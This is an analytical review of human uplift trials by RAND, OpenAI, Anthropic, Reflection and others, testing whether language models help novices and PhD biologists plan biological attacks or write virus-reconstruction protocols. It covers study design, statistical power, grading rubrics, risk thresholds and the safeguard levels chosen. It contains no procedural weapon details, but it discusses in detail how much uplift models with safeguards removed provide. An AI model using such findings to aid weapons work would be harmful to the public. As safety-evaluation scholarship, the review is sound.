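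The experts' larger gain from such an early model is surprising, because in both of the invented cases a model that scores below the expert helps only the novice. Experts could have gained more from GPT-4 by combining its answers with their own knowledge. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI saw that experts asked more detailed questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests a similar advantage for users with some university training in biology, who can ask more precise questions than complete novices and better judge the answers.

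The main alternative explanation is that only experts had the research version of GPT-4, which did not refuse requests. That version also wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures and cited sources, some of which it had invented. If longer and more detailed answers score better, experts could have gained more even if both tiers used the model equally well.

Outright refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. The text search found refusals, or technical errors that looked like refusals, in about 10% of students' conversations. If GPT-4 gave no help in those conversations and normal help in the rest, the students' gain without refusals would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.25, still far less than 0.88. But students may also have avoided direct questions or accepted vague answers because they expected a refusal, and a count of refusals would not include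 those cases.

Supervision was also stricter for the experts. They worked at a secure site without their phones, and a proctor in the room watched their screens. The students' sessions were proctored without those extra measures, and about half the students used language models every day. If any students in the control group secretly used a chatbot, the trial would have underestimated the students' uplift. There is no evidence that anyone did, and OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who used one.

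OpenAI warned against comparing the tiers because its students were so educated and experienced. That should have made them more like the experts, which may have hidden part of a real difference between the tiers. The different versions of GPT-4 would have exaggerated the difference, so the 0.63 could be too high or too low.

OpenAI removed the main confound in its next trial. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. Because both groups used both versions, the trial could separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise.

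### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI described its result as "at most a mild uplift" that was not large enough to be conclusive. That description depends on how the researchers tested for significance. They ran a separate test for each combination of task, measure and tier, which meant ten tests for accuracy alone. If GPT-4 made no difference and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level.

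To prevent such false alarms, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each would have to meet a level of 0.5% instead of 5%. None of the differences met the corrected level. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested, since no correction would have been needed.

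Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the real result was in the footnote. The Bonferroni correction, he wrote, is meant to stop researchers from trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting whichever one happens to work. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate, and should have answered it with a single test. He thought the correction made the risk look smaller than the data suggested, but he assumed this was a mistake and not deliberate.

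He is right that the correction was a poor fit for that question. It is meant for testing whether GPT-4 helped on any particular task, and a model that helped a little on every task could show no statistically significant effect in any of the ten tests. The correction is also stricter than necessary when results are related, as they are here because the same people did all five tasks.

The uncorrected test is weaker evidence than it might seem, though. With two tiers and several measures, even someone who tested only totals would have had several to choose from. The footnote gives no p-value and does not identify the tier. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only improvement, so a smaller gain was enough to reach significance. If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain must have been at least 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary within a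 group). That would be a moderate gain, but it could have passed the 5% level only narrowly. Marcus himself called for a larger trial of experts with one test chosen in advance, which would avoid the problem.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are less convincing. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compares this to five coins all landing tails, which happens by chance one time in 32. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, the chance of all five results favouring it would be higher than that, because the results are not independent. If the experts who happened to get GPT-4 were slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better on every task.

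Marcus also points to one task on which 1 of 25 experts scored at least 8 out of 10 without GPT-4 and 4 of 25 did with it, which he describes as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. If five of the 50 experts would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also picked this task after seeing the results for all five tasks. He has a good reason to look at high scores, though, since in this field one person who succeeds could matter more than the average.

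His most important point is that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. This applies even more to RAND, whose sample was smaller. The gains of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale and −0.22 on RAND's do not contradict each other. OpenAI's gain is about a tenth of the range of its scale. The same share of RAND's range would be 0.78 points, just inside the confidence interval for RAND's result. The trials also differed in their models, tasks and scoring, and OpenAI lists the non-refusing version among the possible reasons for the different conclusions.

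Walsh also raises a problem with the accuracy score. Someone who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same part of the task, so a person with one early mistake could score about as low as a person who knew almost nothing. The rule is realistic, because failing an early step would stop a real attempt, but it can hide partial knowledge that a model supplied. Walsh is mistaken, however, in saying that OpenAI used a single threat scenario, since each of the five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent.

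OpenAI's data are moderate evidence that a non-refusing GPT-4 helped experts write more accurate answers, but much weaker evidence that it helped experts *more* than it helped students. Even if the experts' gain is statistically significant and the students' gain is not, the difference between the two gains may not be significant, so it needs to be tested separately.

### How many people a comparison of tiers needs

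The power of a study is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires a true effect about 2.80 times its standard error, which is the typical error from testing a limited number of people. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% power.

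Suppose each of four groups has 25 people, and scores vary equally within each group. One tier's uplift is the difference between two group averages, so its standard error is √(2/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations. The smallest uplift the study can detect with 80% power is therefore 2.80 × 0.28, or about 0.79 standard deviations.

A tier difference has a larger standard error because it combines four averages, one from each group. The standard error is √(4/25), or 0.40, so the smallest detectable tier difference is 2.80 × 0.40, or 1.12 standard deviations. If GPT-4 had no effect on students, it would have to lift the average expert above about 87% of unaided experts to produce a difference that large.

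| People in each group | People in all | Detectable uplift in one tier | Detectable tier difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 350 | 1,400 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A tier difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be modest but could still matter. Detecting one would take about 350 people in each group (2.80 divided by 0.3, squared, then multiplied by 4), or 1,400 in all, half of them with PhDs. With OpenAI's 25 in each group, a true tier difference of 0.3 would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. Any significant result would greatly exaggerate the true difference, because the observed difference would have to be nearly 0.8 to be significant.

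In OpenAI's trial, the two tiers' gains in accuracy differed by 0.63 points on the ten-point scale. That difference would be statistically significant only if scores within each group had a standard deviation below 0.8 points. But the experts' gain of 0.88 would then exceed one standard deviation, and a test of total accuracy would give a p-value below 0.001. That would make it odd to call the evidence for expert uplift inconclusive. The scores probably varied too much for the trial to show which tier gained more.

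OpenAI's correction for multiple tests made uplift even harder to detect. If it corrected for ten tests, uplift on any single task within one tier would have to be about 0.97 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if GPT-4 helped people substantially.

A trial with 1,400 people would be hard to run. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, so 700 experts working about three hours each would cost $210,000 in pay alone. Specialists would also have to grade 7,000 answers instead of 500. The larger obstacle may be security, because every participant learns something about creating biological threats. OpenAI kept its sample small for that reason.

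Better measurement can reduce the number of people needed. If everyone first took a similar test without a model, and those scores explained half of the variation in the final ones, detecting a tier difference of 0.3 would still take about 175 people in each group, or 700 in total. A one-sided significance test would also reduce the number, but it would be hard to justify because there are good arguments for expecting either tier to gain more.

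### How later work used the null results

Some researchers soon used the lack of a significant gain to argue that the risk was low. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and concluded that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. It also cited the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government commission that reached a similar view in January 2024.

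The conclusion may be right for models of that period, but two small trials are weak support for it. The review's table of studies lists every comparison with internet access as finding a non-significant increase in risk, although RAND found a small decrease. The table also includes Anthropic's report of a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but marks its statistical significance as unclear. Peppin and colleagues have a stronger argument that does not depend on the significance tests. An attacker needs more than information, and neither trial tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

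Gryphon Scientific took part in most of the early studies. It supplied 18 of RAND's participants and two of the eight specialists who scored the plans, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. The RAND and OpenAI trials are therefore less independent than they look, because if Gryphon overlooked something that makes an answer dangerous, that could have affected both.

RAND has since published the opposite conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that earlier safety assessments relied too heavily on the idea that biological work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. They questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that they could already guide a motivated user. This does not contradict the earlier exercise, which tested models from 2023. The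 evidence also differs, because Brent and McKelvey examined what models could explain and had no internet-only group to show how much of it a person could have found by searching.

Not all later planning trials were larger or better controlled. Meta's researchers did calculate in advance how many participants they needed, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift among two-person teams, whereas Anthropic later found gains in its own trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes its trial with novices as "small-N" and not statistically significant. That trial compared Reflection's model with another model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone, so it did not measure uplift.

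## Later planning trials with people who lack specialist training

In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people with only the internet scored 25% on average for a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant made at least one critical error. No planning trial of 2023 models had found a gain close to that size. The result is good evidence that Opus 4 helped non-specialists write better plans, but weaker evidence of how fast models were improving, because Anthropic's graders changed their rubric between trials and RAND's exercise differed from Anthropic's trials in almost every part of its design.

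### Anthropic's trials up to Claude Opus 4

In 2024, Anthropic reported the "minor uplift" for Claude 3 that Peppin and colleagues list in their review. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* concludes that the model stayed below the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, and adds that the company's expert consultants agreed. Anthropic also suspected that its tests had not drawn out everything the model could do. Its conclusion does not include a percentage to compare with the later results.

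In early 2025, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with its own employees and one with outside participants from the company Sepal AI. Everyone had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric that gave marks for key steps.

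Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes much the same design. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through Sepal AI and Mercor, had up to two days. They could use a research tool and the models' extended thinking mode, in which a model reasons for longer before it answers. Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use either.

| Model and participants | Internet only | With the model | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
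|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 26 points | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 30 points | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic calls the outside participants novices but does not report their education or say that it assigned people to the groups at random. With fewer than a dozen people in a group, a few who knew some biology could noticeably shift the group's average.

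The company also doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval is about 25 to 51 points for Opus 4's gain and about 5 to 29 for Sonnet 4's. If they are 95% margins of error for each average, the intervals widen to about 20 to 56 and 0 to 34. Opus 4's gain is well above zero under both interpretations, but the interval for Sonnet 4's gain extends down to about zero under the second.

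With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores varied about twice as much among people who had the model as among people who did not. Some participants apparently benefited far more than others, and one Anthropic employee scored 91%. But nobody in either trial, with or without the model, wrote a convincing plan free of critical failures, so even the plan that scored 91% was not workable. The trial with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced no such plan either. If success requires avoiding critical failures, no participant crossed the threshold with any of the three models.

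The average does not show some of the progress. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A plan with a few fatal errors still does not work, but it leaves a person fewer errors to fix by other means.

### What changed between the trials

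The first two rows of the table are not comparable with the last two, because Deloitte updated the rubric between the trials. On the updated version, Anthropic puts the relative gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53 instead of about 2.1, which removes about half of the improvement over the control group. The new rubric is probably why Sonnet 4 appears to have helped people less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

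On the updated rubric, the relative gains are 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The increase from 1.53 to 1.70 is far too small to interpret with groups of this size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done about as well in its trials as its predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is therefore no clear evidence that people's gains grew across these three versions of Sonnet.

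Opus 4's lead over Sonnet 4 is better evidence that the choice of model affects scores. Anthropic compares both models with the same control average, and the task, graders and rubric appear to have been the same too. Opus 4's users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4's, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 33 if the ± figures are standard deviations. However, the participants used an early version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the one it released. If so, the result exaggerates the gap between the released models, but that wouldn't undermine the more general conclusion that people do better with a more capable model.

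The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 is harder to attribute to the models. Anthropic describes the earlier experiment as the same trial, which suggests that the task did not change, but the participants did. It does not say whether Deloitte also re-marked the earlier control group's plans or compared the old assisted scores with the new control group. The model versions also varied. According to a caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the Sepal AI participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only one of which it describes as built to refuse less. The employees used either another preview or the ordinary commercial version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If some of these versions refused requests, the trials would have underestimated what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could add, and the later rise would partly reflect fewer refusals.

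### The thresholds and Epoch AI's criticism

Anthropic had judged that a relative gain of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a gain of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Before the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had also committed to treating an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of dangerous ability, and scores below 50% as a sign that several key steps were wrong.

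The upper threshold, five times the control score, may have been impossible to reach on this test. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic does not state whether a score can exceed 100%. If it can't, the largest possible relative gain was 4.

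Anthropic's alternative to the relative gain of 5, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, doesn't solve the problem. If raw uplift is the assisted score minus the control score, reaching 0.8 would require an assisted score of 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided that difference by the assisted score. In that case, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a relative gain of 5, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

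Only the lower threshold could therefore have made a difference. It corresponds to an assisted score of 70%, and Opus 4's users averaged 63%. Their relative gain of 2.53 was below the threshold, but on the same assumptions as before (nine people in a group, ± figures as standard deviations), its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, and was right to do so given how imprecise the estimate is.

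A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic derived these thresholds for a trial under real-world conditions. A person whose chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 has a relative gain of 5, but a ratio of marks on a rubric is a poor guide to a ratio of chances. The control group earned 25% of the marks even though all its plans contained critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy and describes its use of similar thresholds as conservative. They would be conservative if marks rose more easily than real chances of success, but the control group's score limits the ratio of marks to 4, which makes them less conservative.

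Ho and Berg complain more broadly that outsiders have to take such results on trust. Anthropic has not published the rubric or explained where its thresholds came from. They accept that some secrecy may keep dangerous information from spreading, but argue that this can hardly justify withholding the range of possible scores. They also argue that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work, so they suggest that outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may deserve more trust.

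Sceptics of the threat think that the main obstacles are hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. A planning trial does not measure hands-on skill and only marginally measures laboratory access. Ho and Berg think this objection to written tests is valid but probably overstated, since virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles.

Anthropic had already explained in its system cards that it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and that it shares the full assessment with outside evaluators. In its September 2025 essay, it responds to the doubt about laboratory skill without mentioning Ho and Berg. It concedes that written plans are an imperfect proxy, and points to a small laboratory pilot and a larger study that it was helping to fund. This is a substantial answer to the objection about physical skill, but the essay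 does not include the rubric or explain the thresholds, so the complaint about opaque scoring still stands.

### The decision to apply stricter safeguards

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy uses a series of AI Safety Levels to match safeguards to a model's abilities. A model needs the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to obtain or make and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the less strict ASL-2. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

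The company did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It distinguishes tests that can show a model to be safely below a threshold from harder ones that can show a model to be above it, and it concluded only that it could no longer rule ASL-3 out. The planning trial contributed to that conclusion along with several other tests, which did not all agree:

- On two long virology tasks that the models did without people, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic treats scores below 0.50 as reassuring and scores above 0.80 as a sign of ASL-3 abilities.
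- Deloitte specialists who questioned the models over three days saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process. They also found that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat human experts on 17. The threshold was 27, and two earlier Claude models had managed 18. Anthropic regards this test as unreliable because the human grading varied so much.

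Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company chose to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not the company had shown that they were necessary, so the trial did not prompt the decision either. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready in time and to learn from running them. They include AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful biological information, and tighter security against theft of the model.

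This trial falls well short of showing that novices could succeed, but even evidence this uncertain can justify a reversible precaution. Missing a real danger could lead to a great many deaths, whereas a false alarm would cost Anthropic some money and annoy some legitimate users, and the company kept the option of returning to ASL-2. Ho and Berg similarly find no strong evidence in developers' tests that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they think Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

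In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new kinds, and keeps the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

### Why the result differs from RAND's

Anthropic contrasts its result, in a footnote to its September 2025 essay, with that of a 2023 experiment, clearly RAND's, that found no significant difference. It describes the two designs as similar and attributes the new result to better models. Both trials asked people to plan a biological attack with or without a model, but they had little else in common.

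| | RAND | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking and a research tool |
| Refusals | Ordinary safeguards | Safeguards removed |
| Who wrote a plan | Three researchers, usually with some biology experience among them | Apparently one person, whom Anthropic calls a novice |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to two days |
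| Grading | Eight specialists rated feasibility from 1 to 9 and discussed their ratings | Deloitte staff gave marks for key steps |

The contrast is probably due to improved models or differences in study design rather than chance. The confidence interval for RAND's result extends up to a gain of about 0.8 points, a tenth of its scale's range. Opus 4's gain was 38% of the range of a 0-to-100 scale, equivalent to about 3 points on RAND's scale. This conversion is rough because the two scales measure different things, but RAND would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

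Refusals probably explain only a little of this. In RAND's study, teams using the model that answered more readily did worse than teams using the other model. In OpenAI's study, even a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse raised experts' accuracy by less than one point out of ten.

Time could matter more. A RAND team had up to 240 working hours in all, enough to find a great deal on the web without a model. Over two days, a model could raise a person's score considerably just by finding the same material faster. However, OpenAI's students had only five hours and gained almost nothing. Refusals may have held them back, but a short deadline clearly isn't enough by itself to produce a large gain.

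A novice working alone also has more to gain from a model. Most RAND teams already had someone who knew biology, so a model that supplied the same knowledge would have added little.

Differences in grading are the most serious alternative to Anthropic's explanation. Deloitte's rubric gave marks for each key step, which rewards broad coverage, and language models produce that easily. RAND's panel rated whether the whole plan would work, and its formula penalised plans with one weak half. A plan that covered most steps but contained one fatal mistake could earn most of Deloitte's marks, and RAND's panel could still rate it untenable. Coverage cannot fully explain the results of Opus 4's users, because they also made fewer critical failures. But they all made at least one, so RAND's graders might have scored their plans much closer to the control group's.

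Better models are still likely a large part of the explanation. Opus 4 beat Sonnet 4 under nearly identical conditions, and a non-refusing GPT-4 had helped even experts only a little. The two designs can't show how large a part. An inexpensive way to find out would be to repeat Anthropic's trial with a third group using a 2023 model, graded with the same rubric.

### Other developers and later trials

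In mid-2025, Anthropic was almost the only developer publishing results of this kind. That July, the Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. The comparison must concern then-current models, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 with people and Meta had done the same with Llama 3.

Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and likewise found that only Anthropic claimed to have run written uplift trials with its current models. As a result, nobody could tell how much OpenAI's o4-mini, which Ho and Berg considered about as capable overall as Opus 4, would have helped novices. Benchmarks made up about half of OpenAI's biological tests and four-fifths of Google DeepMind's, compared with two-fifths of Anthropic's. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg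 found no published information about completed biological tests by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

After Opus 4, Anthropic shifted its attention to more skilled users. For Claude Opus 4.1, it lists automated tests for ASL-3 and a set of tests for ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In a later system card, Anthropic lists an ASL-4 virology uplift trial but no acquisition-planning trial. This is understandable, because another novice trial is unlikely to change how the company releases a model that already has ASL-3 protections. But these system cards give no novice scores for models after Opus 4, so they don't show whether novices' gains kept growing, which would have been useful to know at that point.

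In 2026, Amazon tested non-specialists in a pre-release trial by Gupta and colleagues, whose participants had taken some college biology. Gupta and colleagues describe Anthropic's earlier assessments as qualitative expert judgments without control groups or thresholds fixed in advance. This is wrong for the 2025 planning trials, which had internet-only control groups, numerical scores and, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a threshold that Anthropic had registered beforehand. They also criticise the lack of randomisation, which is fairer because Anthropic never mentions any.

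The trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* recruited 20 people with even less preparation. They had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan using only the model they were given, without knowing which one it was. Participants using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 on the composite score, and those using Reflection's own model, Beam, averaged 0.4.

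One outlier strongly affected that comparison. If each group had ten people, a single score of 60 would add 6 points to a group's average, nearly the whole difference. Reflection's trial had only 20 people and no internet-only group, so it can't support the conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. Still, the low averages suggest that people without any scientific training may get much less from a capable model in an afternoon than Anthropic's participants got from Opus 4 in two days.

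## Planning and protocol trials with PhD-level scientists

Biologists with PhDs have also written better protocols as models have improved. On a virology task that Anthropic used in several trials, they outscored the control group by about 10 points out of 100 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 with Claude Opus 4 and 33 with Claude Opus 4.5. There is no good evidence so far that this uplift has started to shrink. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the gain was smaller or larger than with Opus 4.5 depending on how the results are read, and people with Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than people with any of the earlier models.

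### Virology protocols up to Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic asked PhD-level participants to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Graders gave each protocol a score from 0 to 1 and counted its critical failures, up to 18. Even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable. The control scores and absolute gains in the table are calculated from the assisted scores and relative gains that Anthropic reports.

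| Model | Internet only | With the model | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Both gains rose and critical failures fell with each newer model, but the size of these changes is uncertain. Anthropic later reported in its card for Mythos Preview that ten people had Opus 4.5 and eleven had only the internet. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, as they may have in the company's trial of novices with Opus 4, the 95% confidence interval for the absolute gain with Opus 4.5 would run from about 0.21 to 0.45.

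Both groups had four days in the trial of Opus 4.5, up from two in the trial of Opus 4. The control group with four days scored higher, so Anthropic compared each model's users with the control group from the same trial. This removes the direct benefit of extra time. But the gain from Opus 4.5 might still have been larger or smaller in a two-day trial, because people with the model would have had less time to question it and people without it would have had less time to search the web.

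Anthropic had preregistered two results that it would treat as an important sign of growing ability: a relative gain above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures. The relative gain would have passed 2 if people with Opus 4.5 had averaged one more point out of 100. The average of 5.8 critical failures was further from its threshold. Anthropic decided that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards and released it with the ASL-3 protections it already used for Opus 4.

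### The trial of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a new round of the virology trial. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a human participant, using extra tools. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours over three days, and graders marked their protocols out of 96 points.

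People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview group's protocols as significantly better than the control group's but gives no test result. If Anthropic means statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the groups were so small that the gap on the measure it tested must have been at least about one standard deviation.

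Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are easier to compare with each other than with older models because their users took part under the same conditions. Opus 4.5 users averaged 5.6 critical failures (5.8 in the earlier card), fewer than users of the newer Opus 4.6, but they had an extra day. Each group also had only ten people, so a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two made at least four critical failures. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 had two each, so nobody crossed the threshold if success means a protocol without critical failures. Even when nobody succeeds, a moderate reduction in the average number of failures can greatly raise a small chance of success. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 would leave about one protocol in 3,700 free of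 critical failures, and an average of 4.3 about one in 140. This assumption is unrealistic, because someone who knows the field well would tend to avoid many errors at once, but the calculation illustrates the effect. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

For this trial, Anthropic treated a result as notable only if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, because the task has a published solution. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which is far above that limit but would have met the limit of 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. The stricter limit is defensible, since one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. But anyone who compares only the verdicts on the two models would miss that the Mythos Preview group achieved a result that Anthropic had previously described as an important signal.

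Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist. Its five automated runs averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of people who used the model. The elicitation gap was therefore small, unlike in Merali's experiment with consultants and analysts. The result also means that these biologists' knowledge added little to what the model could do, though the extra tools may have helped the automated runs.

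### From a gain of 1.97 to 1.73

Anthropic shows the average scores for Mythos Preview in a chart but does not state them in the text, and readers have taken different figures from it. On one reading, people with Mythos Preview scored 0.64 and the control group scored 0.37, an absolute gain of 0.27 and a relative gain of 1.73. An unofficial summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives the control group's score as 0.27, which would make the absolute gain 0.37 and the relative gain 2.37 if 0.64 is correct for people with the model. Both gains are smaller than those from Opus 4.5 if the control score was 0.37, and larger if it was 0.27.

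Even if the control score of 0.37 is correct, the fall in relative gain from 1.97 to 1.73 is not a trend. About two-thirds of the fall comes from the higher control score. With the control score of 0.34 from the Opus 4.5 trial, an assisted score of 0.64 would have been a relative gain of 1.89. The newer control group had only six people, so its average would also have been 0.34 if one of them had scored 0.20 lower. Assuming the same standard deviation of 0.13, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.73 runs from about 1.3 to 2.3, so the true gain could easily be the same as with Opus 4.5, or larger.

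The assisted experts' protocols had fewer critical failures in the second trial, an average of 4.3 compared with 5.6 in the first, even though their average score would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.64. The number of critical failures is a better guide than the score to whether a protocol might work. Anthropic does not report the control groups' failures, so these figures are evidence that assisted experts did better in the second trial, but they don't measure uplift.

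A ceiling effect cannot explain a decline here, because participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 below the maximum and those with Mythos Preview scored 0.36 below it. With a control score of 0.37, the relative gain could have reached 2.7. The model's own score, which *Section 2* gives as 0.68 for the automated runs, is a more practical limit. Biologists who mostly rely on the model can't do much better than that until the model improves or they add more knowledge of their own.

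The control group also makes trials from different years harder to compare. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. But people in a recent control group search today's web, which may be more helpful than the web of 2023. If so, these trials underestimate the gain over 2023 tools, and the underestimate grows each year.

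### Later exercises, mostly without a control group

In its other trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model. It describes no internet-only group. Outside graders found no plan that both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. In a separate exercise, specialists in fields such as virology and biological defence used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios that were largely feasible. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. This is plausible, but the exercises can't establish it, because the specialists might have done as well without a model. They also judged their own plans, while outsiders judged the other biologists' plans.

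Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use, does not include the virology protocol trial. Anthropic instead formed five teams of three, each with a PhD-level biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models, much the same mix as in RAND's exercise. The teams reported moderate to high uplift in most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reports are weak evidence of uplift, as METR's first trial with developers showed. The card's one new trial with an internet-only group was in chemistry. Seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three did not, and Anthropic reports a significant gain.

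Another exercise compared specialists with generalists on a defensive task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six PhD-level biologists (three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists) each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours, using Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic regards this as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise.

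The result doesn't show that generalists do better than specialists with Mythos 5. If the teams were equally good, two generalist teams would still take the top two places by chance 20% of the time. The result also doesn't show how much the model helped either group, because nobody did the task without it. The further ahead specialists would have been with only the internet, the more the model helped generalists relative to specialists.

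Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Across both exercises, specialists had no large or consistent lead over biologists from other fields when everyone had a strong model. These results cover only the scores people reach with help, so they would show greater uplift for generalists only if specialists do clearly better unaided.

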